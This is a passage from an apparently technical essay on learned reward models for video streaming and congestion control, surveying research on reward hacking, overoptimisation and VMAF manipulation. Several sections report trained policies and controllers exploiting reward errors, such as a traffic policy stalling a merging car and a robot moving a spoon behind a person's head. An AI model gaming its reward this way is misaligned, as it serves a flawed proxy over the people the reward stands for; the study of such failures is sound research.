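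The most plausible explanation is that the accuracy tests missed the errors that mattered for training a policy. The plain network sometimes gave high scores to sessions with long stalls or poor pictures. Presumably few of the held-out sessions were like this, so the errors barely affected the identity rate, but a policy in training could learn to produce such sessions repeatedly.

The training algorithm matters too. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Pensieve on learned personal rewards, with the same number of scores and the same settings as for Q+. It started with a better policy than Q+ but got steadily worse, while Q+ improved. The researchers attribute the difference to Q+ learning the value of each action and reusing old experience. The two reward models differed, because each learned from its own policy's sessions, but the result suggests that a reward good enough for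 one learning algorithm may not be good enough for another.

### How a 96% accurate model can pick the worst session

A reward model with a small error can pass an accuracy test and still ruin a policy. Suppose a dataset has 1,350 rated sessions, the same number as SQoE-IV, and 27 of them (2%) share an unusual pattern of stalls. The reward model scores these 27 highest, although viewers rated them lowest, and ranks all the other sessions perfectly.

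About 96% of random pairs (0.98 × 0.98) contain no flawed session, so the model still ranks about 96% of pairs correctly. A more realistic model might be right on only 75% of the pairs without a flawed session, and the flaw would then reduce its accuracy from 75% to about 72%. A different choice of test data could easily cause a drop of that size.

A policy does not produce sessions at random, however. Training makes high-scoring sessions more common, and the highest-scoring ones are all flawed. Even mild selection has a strong effect. Suppose a program draws several sessions at random and keeps the one with the highest score:

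| Sessions drawn | Chance of keeping a flawed one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

A less accurate model can produce a much better policy. Suppose another model correctly sorts the sessions into five equal groups, from worst to best, but orders the sessions within each group at random. Two random sessions fall in the same group a fifth of the time, and the model gets half of those pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. A policy that maximises this model's score delivers sessions from the best fifth, while one that maximises the 96% accurate model's score delivers the worst sessions in the dataset. Both results assume that the policy can produce any session, but a real player on a real network can do this only in part.

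In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study error-regret mismatch, which occurs when a reward model has low error on its test data but the policy trained on it has high regret. Regret is how far a policy's true average reward falls short of the best possible. The mismatch usually occurs because training shifts the policy towards sessions that were rare in the data.

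A short calculation shows how low the error would have to be to rule this out. Let *e* be the model's average error on the rated sessions, and let *C* be the largest factor by which a policy makes any kind of session more common than it was in the data. The model's estimate of that policy's average reward can then be wrong by at most *C* × *e*. If the same *C* covers both the best policy and the trained one, the model can underrate the best policy by *Ce* and overrate the trained one by *Ce*. So

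regret ≤ 2 × *C* × *e*

This assumes that training finds the policy with the highest learned reward, and that the data includes every kind of session that either policy produces.

Suppose the true scores in the example run from 0 to 1, with the flawed sessions at 0. If the model scores those sessions 1 and all others correctly, its average error is only 0.02. But a policy that delivers only flawed sessions makes them 50 times as common as in the data, so its estimated reward can be wrong by 50 × 0.02 = 1, the full range of the scale. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 with *C* at 50, the average error would have to be 0.001 or less.

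Real rating data is far from meeting this condition, since SQoE-IV lacks nearly all possible bitrate sequences. If a policy can produce a session that has no counterpart in the data, *C* is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee. Any guarantee then has to come from assumptions about how the model scores unrated sessions, such as the monotonic network's rule about stalls.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

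A reward can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. Suppose a streaming policy's sessions are currently all fairly good. The reward model ranks them perfectly but scores them all between 0.60 and 0.61, because it uses the rest of its scale for much worse sessions that the policy never produces. The differences in reward that should guide training are then tiny.

The variance of the reward across sessions from the current policy measures this spread. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves for language models that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is 10 times as long, and greater accuracy does not shorten it.

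The proof applies to policies that turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. It assumes that training uses policy gradients (which adjust the policy directly to raise its expected reward), with extremely small steps and the exact gradient. In practice, programs estimate the gradient from samples. Razin and colleagues also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. That result needs the stronger assumption that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every possible output, and it doesn't establish how common such pairs of reward models are.

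Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in ordinary training. They used a strong reward model as the truth, so that they could measure progress without asking people. They then trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training comparisons came from the language model's own outputs. They also built a perfectly accurate reward by keeping the truth's ranking of every output but moving the scores closer together. The table shows three of the five trained models and both of the perfectly accurate rewards:

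| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own outputs | Accuracy on outputs from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, scores moved closer | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The truth itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but compressed their scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards even worked better than training directly on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. The negative correlation comes from about half a dozen rewards,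 one of which Razin and colleagues had deliberately made accurate but slow to raise the true reward, so it is not a general law.

Accuracy still mattered in these experiments. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94. In another test, with publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. With longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could begin to fall. Accurate models are usually less vulnerable to this.

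How far these results carry over to networks depends on the training method. Pensieve and Jade both use policy gradients and softmax, so low variance could slow their training. Q+ and the Teams estimator learn in other ways that the proofs don't cover. Slow learning is also a smaller problem in streaming, where simulation is fast and training can continue until the policy stops improving, than in language-model training, which is expensive and often stops after a few passes through the data. A planner such as MPC is even less sensitive to low variance. If its forecast of the network is exact, it only needs its candidate plans ranked correctly, however close their scores are.

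The difference between the two accuracy columns is probably more relevant to streaming. The model that did best on the public dataset did worst on the language model's own outputs, and Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Identity rates on SQoE-IV are like the public-dataset column because the rated sessions came from five older ABR algorithms, so they don't show how well a model ranks a new policy's sessions. To measure that, researchers would have to run the policy and ask people to rate its sessions.

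### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward make no difference to training, and a few speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors have which effect, again for language models trained by policy gradients. In the simplest version of their theory, each possible output has its own score inside the policy, and a higher score makes the output more likely. Training changes this score at the rate

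probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward)

An output therefore becomes more likely if its reward is above average, and it does so faster if it is already common.

This can trap a policy at a mediocre level. Suppose a policy produces excellent sessions 2% of the time, acceptable ones 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.42. The internal score for excellent sessions rises at 0.02 × 1.42, or 0.028, and the score for acceptable sessions at 0.30 × 1.22, or 0.366. The score for acceptable sessions rises about 13 times as fast, so they soon crowd out the excellent ones. Once nearly every session is acceptable, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the policy almost stops changing.

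If the reward model instead wrongly gives acceptable sessions −1, the average falls to −0.96. The rate for excellent sessions is then 0.039, the rate for acceptable ones is slightly negative, and the policy moves straight towards excellent sessions. Shang and colleagues prove that this kind of error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if excellent outputs are rare enough at the start. The error speeds up learning without changing which output is best, so it would not help a policy that had already reached the best output.

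They also identify two kinds of error that are usually harmless. One is a wrong reward that is still below the policy's average at the start of training. Training makes outputs with rewards that low less likely anyway, which is usually harmless unless one of them is actually the best output. The other is a wrong reward for an output that the starting policy almost never produces.

Harmless rare errors seem to contradict the example with 2% of flawed sessions, but 2% is not rare enough. Suppose a policy can produce only two kinds of session, flawed ones with a learned reward of 1 and ordinary ones with 0. The same equation then gives the time until flawed sessions make up half of the total, in arbitrary units:

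| Flawed sessions at the start | Time to reach half |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3 |
| 2% | 28 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 |

A short training run might end before flawed outputs that start at 0.01% have any visible effect, but flawed outputs that start at 2% would probably come to dominate. The formal guarantee requires a much lower starting share. If outputs are represented by vectors of length 1 and the reward error is 1, flawed outputs must start at less than about one in 110,000 for the theorem to guarantee that the policy's probabilities will differ by at most 10% in total after one unit of time.

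The relevant percentage is also how often the starting policy produces flawed sessions, which can be very different from their share of the rated data. For example, an untrained streaming policy picks bitrates almost at random and causes many stalls that would be rare in data collected from sensible algorithms. A neural policy doesn't learn about each kind of session separately. If it learns to take more risks in one situation, it may take more risks in similar ones, so a rare flaw can become common before the policy has produced many sessions that contain it.

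The theory assumes exact gradients and a policy that responds to a single input with one complete output. The proof about mediocre outputs also assumes that making one output more likely doesn't directly make similar ones more likely. A streaming policy makes dozens of linked decisions in each session, under network conditions it doesn't control. The basic point should still hold despite these differences, since it depends only on where the policy starts and which sessions training makes more common.

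Shang and colleagues used the theory to design a new accuracy score for reward models. It doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model gives the worse output less than the policy's average reward. They tested the score by training four language models with 13 reward models each. It usually predicted the true improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to outputs that the policy rarely produces didn't reliably help. If even a measure built for this purpose predicts so little, a difference of a few points in identity rate is a poor basis for choosing between two reward models.

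## How does optimisation exploit or get misled by errors in a learned reward?

Jade's neural model makes an error that is easy to see on a graph. Huang and colleagues held picture quality fixed and plotted the model's score against stall time. With VMAF fixed at 10, an extremely poor picture, the score sometimes rose as the stall got longer. With VMAF at 80, they saw a similar rise at around 0.8 seconds of stalling. The linear model's score fell steadily as stalls lengthened. (The printed linear formula subtracts a stall term whose weight is −0.215, which would reward stalls. The graph suggests that this is only a slip in the notation.)

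### How a controller comes to choose a longer stall

An ABR controller can't request a stall, but it can cause one by choosing too large a chunk. Suppose the player from the first worked example, on its 2-megabit link, must choose between chunks at 1.85 and 2.85 megabits per second, which take 3.7 and 5.7 seconds to download. The learned scores below are invented, but they contain the kind of error that Huang and colleagues found:

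| Buffer (s) | Choice (Mbps) | Stall (s) | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 1.85 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 5.1 | 2.85 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 4.9 | 1.85 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4.9 | 2.85 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

With 5.1 seconds in the buffer, the controller picks the smaller chunk and the video doesn't freeze. With 4.9 seconds, it picks the larger one and the video freezes for 0.8 seconds. A controller that looks further ahead will find that the emptier buffer leads to the higher score. It can lower the buffer to that level by downloading slightly larger chunks beforehand, which also improves the picture. An accurate reward would offset that early gain with a penalty for the later freeze, but the error has removed the penalty.

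A planner such as MPC finds this opportunity by scoring each option. A policy in training finds it by accident, when one of its many early stalls brings a higher return than expected. Jade's sliding window strengthens the effect, because one stall can raise up to seven rewards.

The error at VMAF 10 is harder to exploit because a player rarely gains by staying at such poor quality. It could still mislead a policy that starts out producing very bad sessions, because the score would not reward shorter stalls.

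### Controllers that trusted the neural model

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when a controller optimises the neural model alone. They used recordings of slow connections (up to 6 megabits per second) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, and compared these controllers:

| Controller | Method | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC-lin | Planning | Linear | A little over half of MPC-DNN's stall ratio |
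| MPC-DNN | Planning | Neural | Stall ratio of 11.47% |
| Comyco-lin | Imitation | Linear | Picture quality and stalls similar to Jade-lin's |
| Jade-lin | Reinforcement learning | Linear | Neural score well above Jade-DNN's |
| Jade-DNN | Reinforcement learning | Neural | Stall ratio of 4.1%, neural score 21.17% below Jade-lin's |
| PPO-ptx | Fine-tuning | Neural | Neural score well below Jade's |
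| Jade | Reinforcement learning | Linear, then mostly neural | Best neural score, stall ratio 12.72% lower than PPO-ptx's |

The test video lasts a little over three minutes, so a stall ratio of 11.47% means more than 20 seconds of frozen picture, and 4.1% means about eight seconds. Huang and colleagues treat a ratio under 5% as acceptable. Neither MPC-DNN nor Jade-DNN had better picture quality, so they hadn't simply traded smooth playback for quality.

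### Exploitation or failed optimisation?

Jade-DNN trained on a flawed reward and stalled too much, but the evidence points to failed optimisation rather than reward hacking. In reward hacking the measured reward goes up, and Jade-DNN scored lower than Jade-lin on the neural reward model that Jade-DNN was trained on. Jade-lin is the same kind of policy on the same links, so Jade-DNN could have reached the higher score, but its training didn't find a policy that did.

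The reward may still have caused the failure. Training changes a policy in small steps, each meant to raise its reward. If the reward sometimes rises with longer stalls, it has local maxima, and a policy that starts with many stalls may get stuck at one. It would then finish with a lower reward than a policy that had followed the smoother linear reward. That would explain why Jade did better by starting with the linear reward.

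Another explanation is that Jade-DNN did well in training but adapted badly to new conditions, because its training recordings came from different collections. Comparing the two policies on the training recordings would test this.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used a simple test to tell exploitation from failed optimisation. They worked with simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons labelled with the true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one. Finally, they scored both policies with both rewards:

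| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Learned reward: policy trained on learned / true | True reward: policy trained on learned / true | Success rate: policy trained on learned / true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

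In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward but much lower on the true one. The optimisation had therefore worked, and the error was in the learned reward.

The feeding robot's reward model made such an error because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded attempts. The model learned to give a higher score as the spoon's coordinate along that line decreased, when it should have used the distance to the mouth. The two measures agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the learned score keeps rising beyond that point, so the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head.

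The same test would work for a streaming controller. Engineers would train one policy on the learned reward and another on a reward they trust, then compare the two:

| Higher learned score | Higher ratings from people | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the learned reward | Policy trained on the learned reward | The learned reward helped |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | Policy trained on the trusted reward | Exploitation |
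| Policy trained on the trusted reward | Either | Failed optimisation |

Jade-DNN belongs in the last row. Engineers can detect this failure from the learned scores alone, without new ratings. However, fixing the optimisation doesn't make the reward safe, because a better training method might exploit errors in the reward that the first one missed.

Tien and colleagues also found that irrelevant inputs make exploitation more likely. In the reaching task, removing the inputs that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved the policy but raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly. Jade's neural model may have a similar weakness, because it receives each chunk's bitrate as well as its VMAF, and viewers don't experience bitrate directly. Bitrate may still contain information about the picture that VMAF misses, so only an experiment could show whether removing it would help.

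### Why a wide search is riskier

MPC-DNN stalled far more than Jade-DNN, and the way a planner searches may be part of the reason. Both MPC controllers plan five chunks ahead, which with six bitrates gives 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences. The more sequences a planner compares, the more likely that at least one score is much too high.

Suppose the model's errors were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest error would grow with the number of sequences as follows:

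| Chunks planned ahead | Sequences | Average largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 36 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 216 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 3.8 |

This makes the winning plan's score unreliable, but the plan can still be good. Suppose the plans' true scores also follow a standard normal distribution, independent of the errors. On average, half of the winner's lead over the average plan is then real. Picking the best of six plans improves the true score by 0.9, and picking the best of 7,776 improves it by 2.7. The wider search therefore finds a better plan, even though it overestimates that plan's score by more.

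A wider search does harm when large errors are concentrated in bad plans. This is quite likely in streaming, because a planner has to score sequences that no sensible player would choose. On a 2-megabit link with eight seconds in the buffer, five chunks at 4.3 megabits per second would cause 19 seconds of stalling. The rated sessions came from working ABR algorithms, so the model probably learned little about sessions like this. If it greatly overestimates the reward of even one bad plan, the planner can choose that plan.

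Real errors are also correlated. Two plans that differ only in their last chunk give the model nearly the same inputs, so their errors will be similar. The planner has far fewer than 7,776 separate chances to find a large error, so 3.8 is too high an estimate. But correlation also means that one mistake can affect many similar plans, such as all those with a stall of about 0.8 seconds, and some of those plans will usually be available.

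A policy in training searches more gradually, making small changes to its current behaviour, so it may never try the strangest sequences. This fits Jade-DNN's lower stall ratio, but poor throughput forecasts in MPC could also explain the difference. MPC must predict how fast the next chunks will arrive, and if the link slows down, a plan that looked safe will stall. MPC-lin presumably used the same forecasts and stalled about 6% of the time even with the linear reward, so forecasting errors may account for many of the stalls.

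Forecast errors alone can't explain why the stall ratio nearly doubled when only the reward changed, but they may have combined with a problem in the reward. If the neural reward favours plans that leave little video in the buffer, the same forecast error will cause a longer stall. Running both planners in a simulator, with perfect forecasts taken from the recording, would help separate the causes. If MPC-DNN still stalled much more, the reward would be the likely cause.

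### When is exploitation possible?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its average return under another. The two rewards are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

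Switching from π to π′ raises the return under the first reward and lowers it under the second. The definition doesn't depend on how large the disagreement is or whether training would ever make that switch.

The sessions from the first worked example show how easily two rewards meet this definition. Writing a stall weight of 4.0 instead of the correct 4.3 seemed harmless there, because the greedy session still scored below the cautious one. Now add a plain session, with all four chunks at 1.20 megabits per second and no stalls:

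| Session | Correct score (weight 4.3) | Measured score (weight 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| Plain | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Greedy | 4.67 | 5.00 |

Switching from the plain session to the greedy one raises the measured score by 0.20 but lowers the correct score by 0.13. The best session is the same under both weights, so thorough training would still find it. But training that starts from the plain session and stops at the greedy one would leave viewers worse off.

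Skalse and colleagues prove that such disagreements are almost unavoidable. Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward defines a direction in which the return rises fastest. If these directions differ for two rewards, some small change to the policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A policy that gives every action some probability can be changed slightly in any direction. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove the problem, because those sets also leave room for small changes.

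If the set of policies is finite, there is always a reward that differs from the true one but never reverses its ranking of any two policies. For example, it might give two policies the same value when one is slightly better. But a reward model fitted to ratings is unlikely to have this property.

In practice, almost every learned reward is hackable, so calling a reward hackable doesn't tell us whether it is dangerous or safe. Skalse and colleagues stress that being hackable far from guarantees that a reward will be hacked. Their definition also counts a reward as hackable when it undervalues some behaviour, even though training is unlikely to find that behaviour. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions, whereas throughput and buffer levels vary continuously.

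### How much optimisation is too much?

The best-known measurements of reward exploitation come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then tracked the true reward as they optimised language models against the smaller models.

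They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score, much as a planner keeps the plan with the highest predicted score. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the learned score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved a language model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. Writing d for its square root, they found that these formulas fit the gain in true score:

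Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives a true score that peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 1.0. This corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a d of about 3.2 and a gain of only 0.66. The extra search makes the result worse, although the chosen answer has a higher learned score. Gao and colleagues proposed their best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

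Gao and colleagues discuss two main causes of the gap between the learned and true scores. The first is that any high learned score is partly due to chance error, so the true score rises more slowly than the learned one. With independent normal errors, as in the planning example, this alone never makes the true score fall. The second is that optimisation produces answers unlike the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from this second cause, but they didn't test the causes separately, so this is an interpretation.

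Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores and less exploitation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised had little effect on when the true score peaked, but only two sizes were tested. A penalty on divergence, a common safeguard, had much the same effect as stopping optimisation early.

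The divergence can't be used to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the language model much further for the same gain. The experiment also can't detect differences between what raters choose and what people want, since a model supplied all the ratings. To draw the same curve for a streaming policy, researchers would need viewers to rate its sessions at several stages of training.

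### More recent results

Later work found the same pattern in training methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to methods that adjust a language model directly from preferences. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. In 2025, Fluri and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation based on the mismatch between test error and regret described earlier.

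The most recent follow-up examines how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence that the optimisation may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the chance that a rated answer is relevant to a new question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further from its starting point can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model.

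Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M, the number of comparisons, by increasing it from 600 to 300,000 and using a 70-billion-parameter model to provide the true scores. The highest true score they reached closely followed the square root of log M, which rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase. For their smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly.

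The proof also helps explain why Jade's millions of training pairs may offer less protection than their number suggests. The limit depends on how many different answers appear in the comparisons, and M matters only because each comparison can introduce at most two new answers. Jade's 5.77 million pairs contain at most 1,350 sessions. If we treat each session as an answer and set p to 1, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations, compared with 5.7 if every pair had introduced two new sessions. This is a rough analogy, because the theory assumes that a rating for one answer says nothing about any other, while an experience model can apply what it learns to similar sessions.

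### Better controllers can do worse

Exploitation can also appear when the reward stays the same but the controller becomes more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game. They wrote nine flawed rewards by hand and trained policies of different sizes on them. Five of the rewards led to worse true outcomes, and in four of those cases the outcome worsened suddenly once the policy network passed a certain size.

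In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones learned to stop the merging car so that cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the merging car was stuck.

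The small networks' behaviour gave little warning of this change. Checking the correlation between the flawed and true rewards wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it was high in most of the tasks. A streaming service that replaces a small policy network with a larger one should therefore test the reward again, even if the reward has worked well for years.

Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely a car could control its acceleration. Finer control left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true one. This may matter for bandwidth estimators, whose output isn't limited to a few fixed values as Pensieve's is. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one traffic simulation with a hand-written reward.

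Unexpected solutions are still common in newer systems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who built or studied them, and several involve exploiting a reward. The collection is useful for its variety, but its cases were chosen for being surprising, so it can't show how often exploitation happens.

### What the controller is able to change

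A controller can exploit an error only if its actions can produce sessions that the reward model scores wrongly. In research on VMAF, for example, people have found ways to raise the score without making the picture look better.

An early demonstration, *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), raised VMAF scores by adjusting the colour and contrast of four videos. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021), Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues put those gains at 5% to 6% and achieved much larger ones. They applied filters to 618 videos and searched automatically for the settings that raised VMAF most. The most effective filter, which strengthens contrast separately in each part of the picture, raised the score by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%. An unaltered video scores about 100 when compared with itself, so the largest gains lie far outside VMAF's normal range.

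Siniukov and colleagues then showed pairs of differently processed images from six videos to 114 people. The filters had raised VMAF by an average of 46%, but people chose the original over a filtered version 58.3% of the time. Some filters made the picture clearly worse. One, which adjusts the range of brightness, got the best ratings of all, so a higher VMAF score can reflect a real improvement. The VMAF gains also remained after compression with x265, a common video encoder.

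VMAF's developers had already released a version called VMAF NEG (for "no enhancement gain") to resist this kind of manipulation. It reduced the problem, but a combination of two filters still raised the NEG score by up to 23.6%, and by more than 5% in 15 of 22 videos.

A system that controls the encoder or the filters could learn such tricks by itself if its reward included VMAF. An ordinary ABR controller can't, because it chooses among already encoded versions of the video and can't alter their pixels. It can still choose a version whose VMAF score overstates its quality, and it can exploit errors in how the reward model scores stalls and quality changes. It has fewer ways to exploit the reward than an encoder has, although even six bitrates can produce an enormous number of different sessions.

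The Teams bandwidth estimator falls between these two cases. Its output sets a target bitrate for the encoder, so it affects the picture only indirectly. If a controller directly set the resolution, compression level and frame rate that its reward depends on, it would have many more ways to score well while making the picture look bad.

Restricting the player's actions doesn't help if the encoder has already inflated the quality scores. Siniukov and colleagues cite a study in which an encoder tuned for VMAF used filtering to cut bitrate by 37.91% at the same VMAF score, compared with 4.69% from better compression choices alone. If a streaming service encoded its videos this way, part of each VMAF score could reflect the filtering rather than a better picture. An ABR controller trained on those scores would then favour the inflated versions, even though it doesn't alter the video itself.

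## What can a reward leave out even if it predicts ratings well?

Even if a reward model had none of these errors, a controller trained with it could still do harm. Each rating it learns from is one person's judgment of one short clip. The ratings contain no information about other people on the same connection, the cost of the data, or whether the viewer came back the next day. More ratings of the same kind would make the predictions more accurate but would not add this information.

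### Other people on the same link

Suppose, as an invented example, that two video calls share a link that carries 4 megabits per second. If they send more than that, the link drops the excess, and both calls lose the same percentage of their packets. Each call's score is the megabits per second that arrive, minus the fraction of its packets lost. Suppose also that this score predicts each participant's rating perfectly.

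| A sends (Mbps) | B sends (Mbps) | Packets lost | A's score | B's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 2.20 | 1.40 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

A's policy raises its own score by 0.20 by sending faster, which lowers B's score by 0.60. B's policy then gains 0.27 by doing the same, and both calls end up with lower scores than they started with. Neither policy can fix this alone, because a call that went back to 2 megabits per second while the other kept sending faster would score only 1.40.

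A simulator that replays recorded throughput, as Pensieve's does, can't show a policy taking bandwidth from other users, because the recorded throughput stays the same however much the policy downloads.

The clearest real examples come from congestion control, the software that decides how fast a connection sends. Aurora, a controller trained by reinforcement learning, has a hand-built reward that counts only its own connection's throughput, delay and packet loss. Liao, Tian and colleagues (*Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control*, 2024) ran several Aurora connections over an 80-megabit link and found that Aurora left competing connections no bandwidth.

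*Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026) reports a milder result from its own copy of Aurora. Two Aurora connections shared a link fairly evenly, perhaps because the policy had learned to back off quickly after training with frequent random packet loss. But against CUBIC, a widely used rule-based algorithm, Aurora took 9.5 times as much bandwidth. The paper is a student report that used a simple simulator and a single random seed, so the exact ratio means little. Still, the results suggest that the harm from a selfish reward depends on the training conditions and on which other algorithms are using the link.

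Video players have less direct control over their share of bandwidth. *On the Efficiency and Fairness of Multiplayer HTTP-based Adaptive Video Streaming* (2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which each player picks its own bitrate and the link divides the bandwidth, with no messages between them. Players still affect each other. In *CANE* (2023), Hosseinzadeh, Shankar and colleagues connected four players through one router and replayed 50 bandwidth recordings. When YouTube and MPC players shared the link, the YouTube players did better than they did among themselves, and the MPC players did worse. MPC shared the link well with BOLA, another adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm, so mixing algorithms isn't always harmful.

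None of these controllers trained on a model of human ratings. A learned reward that scores only one user's experience also leaves out other traffic, but we can only infer its effect on that traffic from this evidence. The live test of the Teams estimator reported measures only for the calls, so it doesn't show how other traffic was affected.

### Rewards designed for sharing

A reward can make sharing worthwhile even when a controller can't see the other connections. Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, gave every connection this reward:

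r = −(target − inflation × √rate)²

Inflation is the current round-trip time divided by the round-trip time on an empty network. Every connection has the same target, and it gets the best possible reward, 0, when its inflation × √rate equals that target.

Suppose the target is 1, four connections share a link, and queueing has doubled the round-trip time. A connection using 36% of the link's capacity gets 2 × √0.36 = 1.2, so it can improve its reward by slowing down. One using 16% gets 2 × √0.16 = 0.8 and should speed up. Both reach the target at 25%, the equal share. Tessler and colleagues use an approximation in which N connections at the ideal rate raise the round-trip time by a factor of √N. Since √N × √(1/N) is always 1, the same target works for any number of connections, and none of them needs a count of the others.

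They prove that the only stable outcome is an equal split, assuming that all connections through a congested point have about the same inflation. A trained policy may still miss that outcome. They trained theirs with two, four and eight senders and tested it with many more. With 128 connections, the slowest ran at 95% of the speed of the fastest. That fell to 70% with 1,024 connections, 44% with 4,096 and 29% with 8,192, where an existing rule-based algorithm reached 64%. The training method also mattered, because PPO failed to learn a usable policy from the same reward.

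Liao and colleagues included fairness directly in the reward. Their controller, Astraea, trains with several connections at once and receives a reward based on all of them, but needs only its own measurements once deployed. They report that connections share capacity nearly equally. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) tested Astraea independently and found good fairness for round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds, the range used in training, but declining fairness from 160 to 200. They also found that Astraea's published code sets up test links with fair queueing, in which the link itself divides capacity between connections. That would have made Astraea look fairer in the original results than it was on its own.

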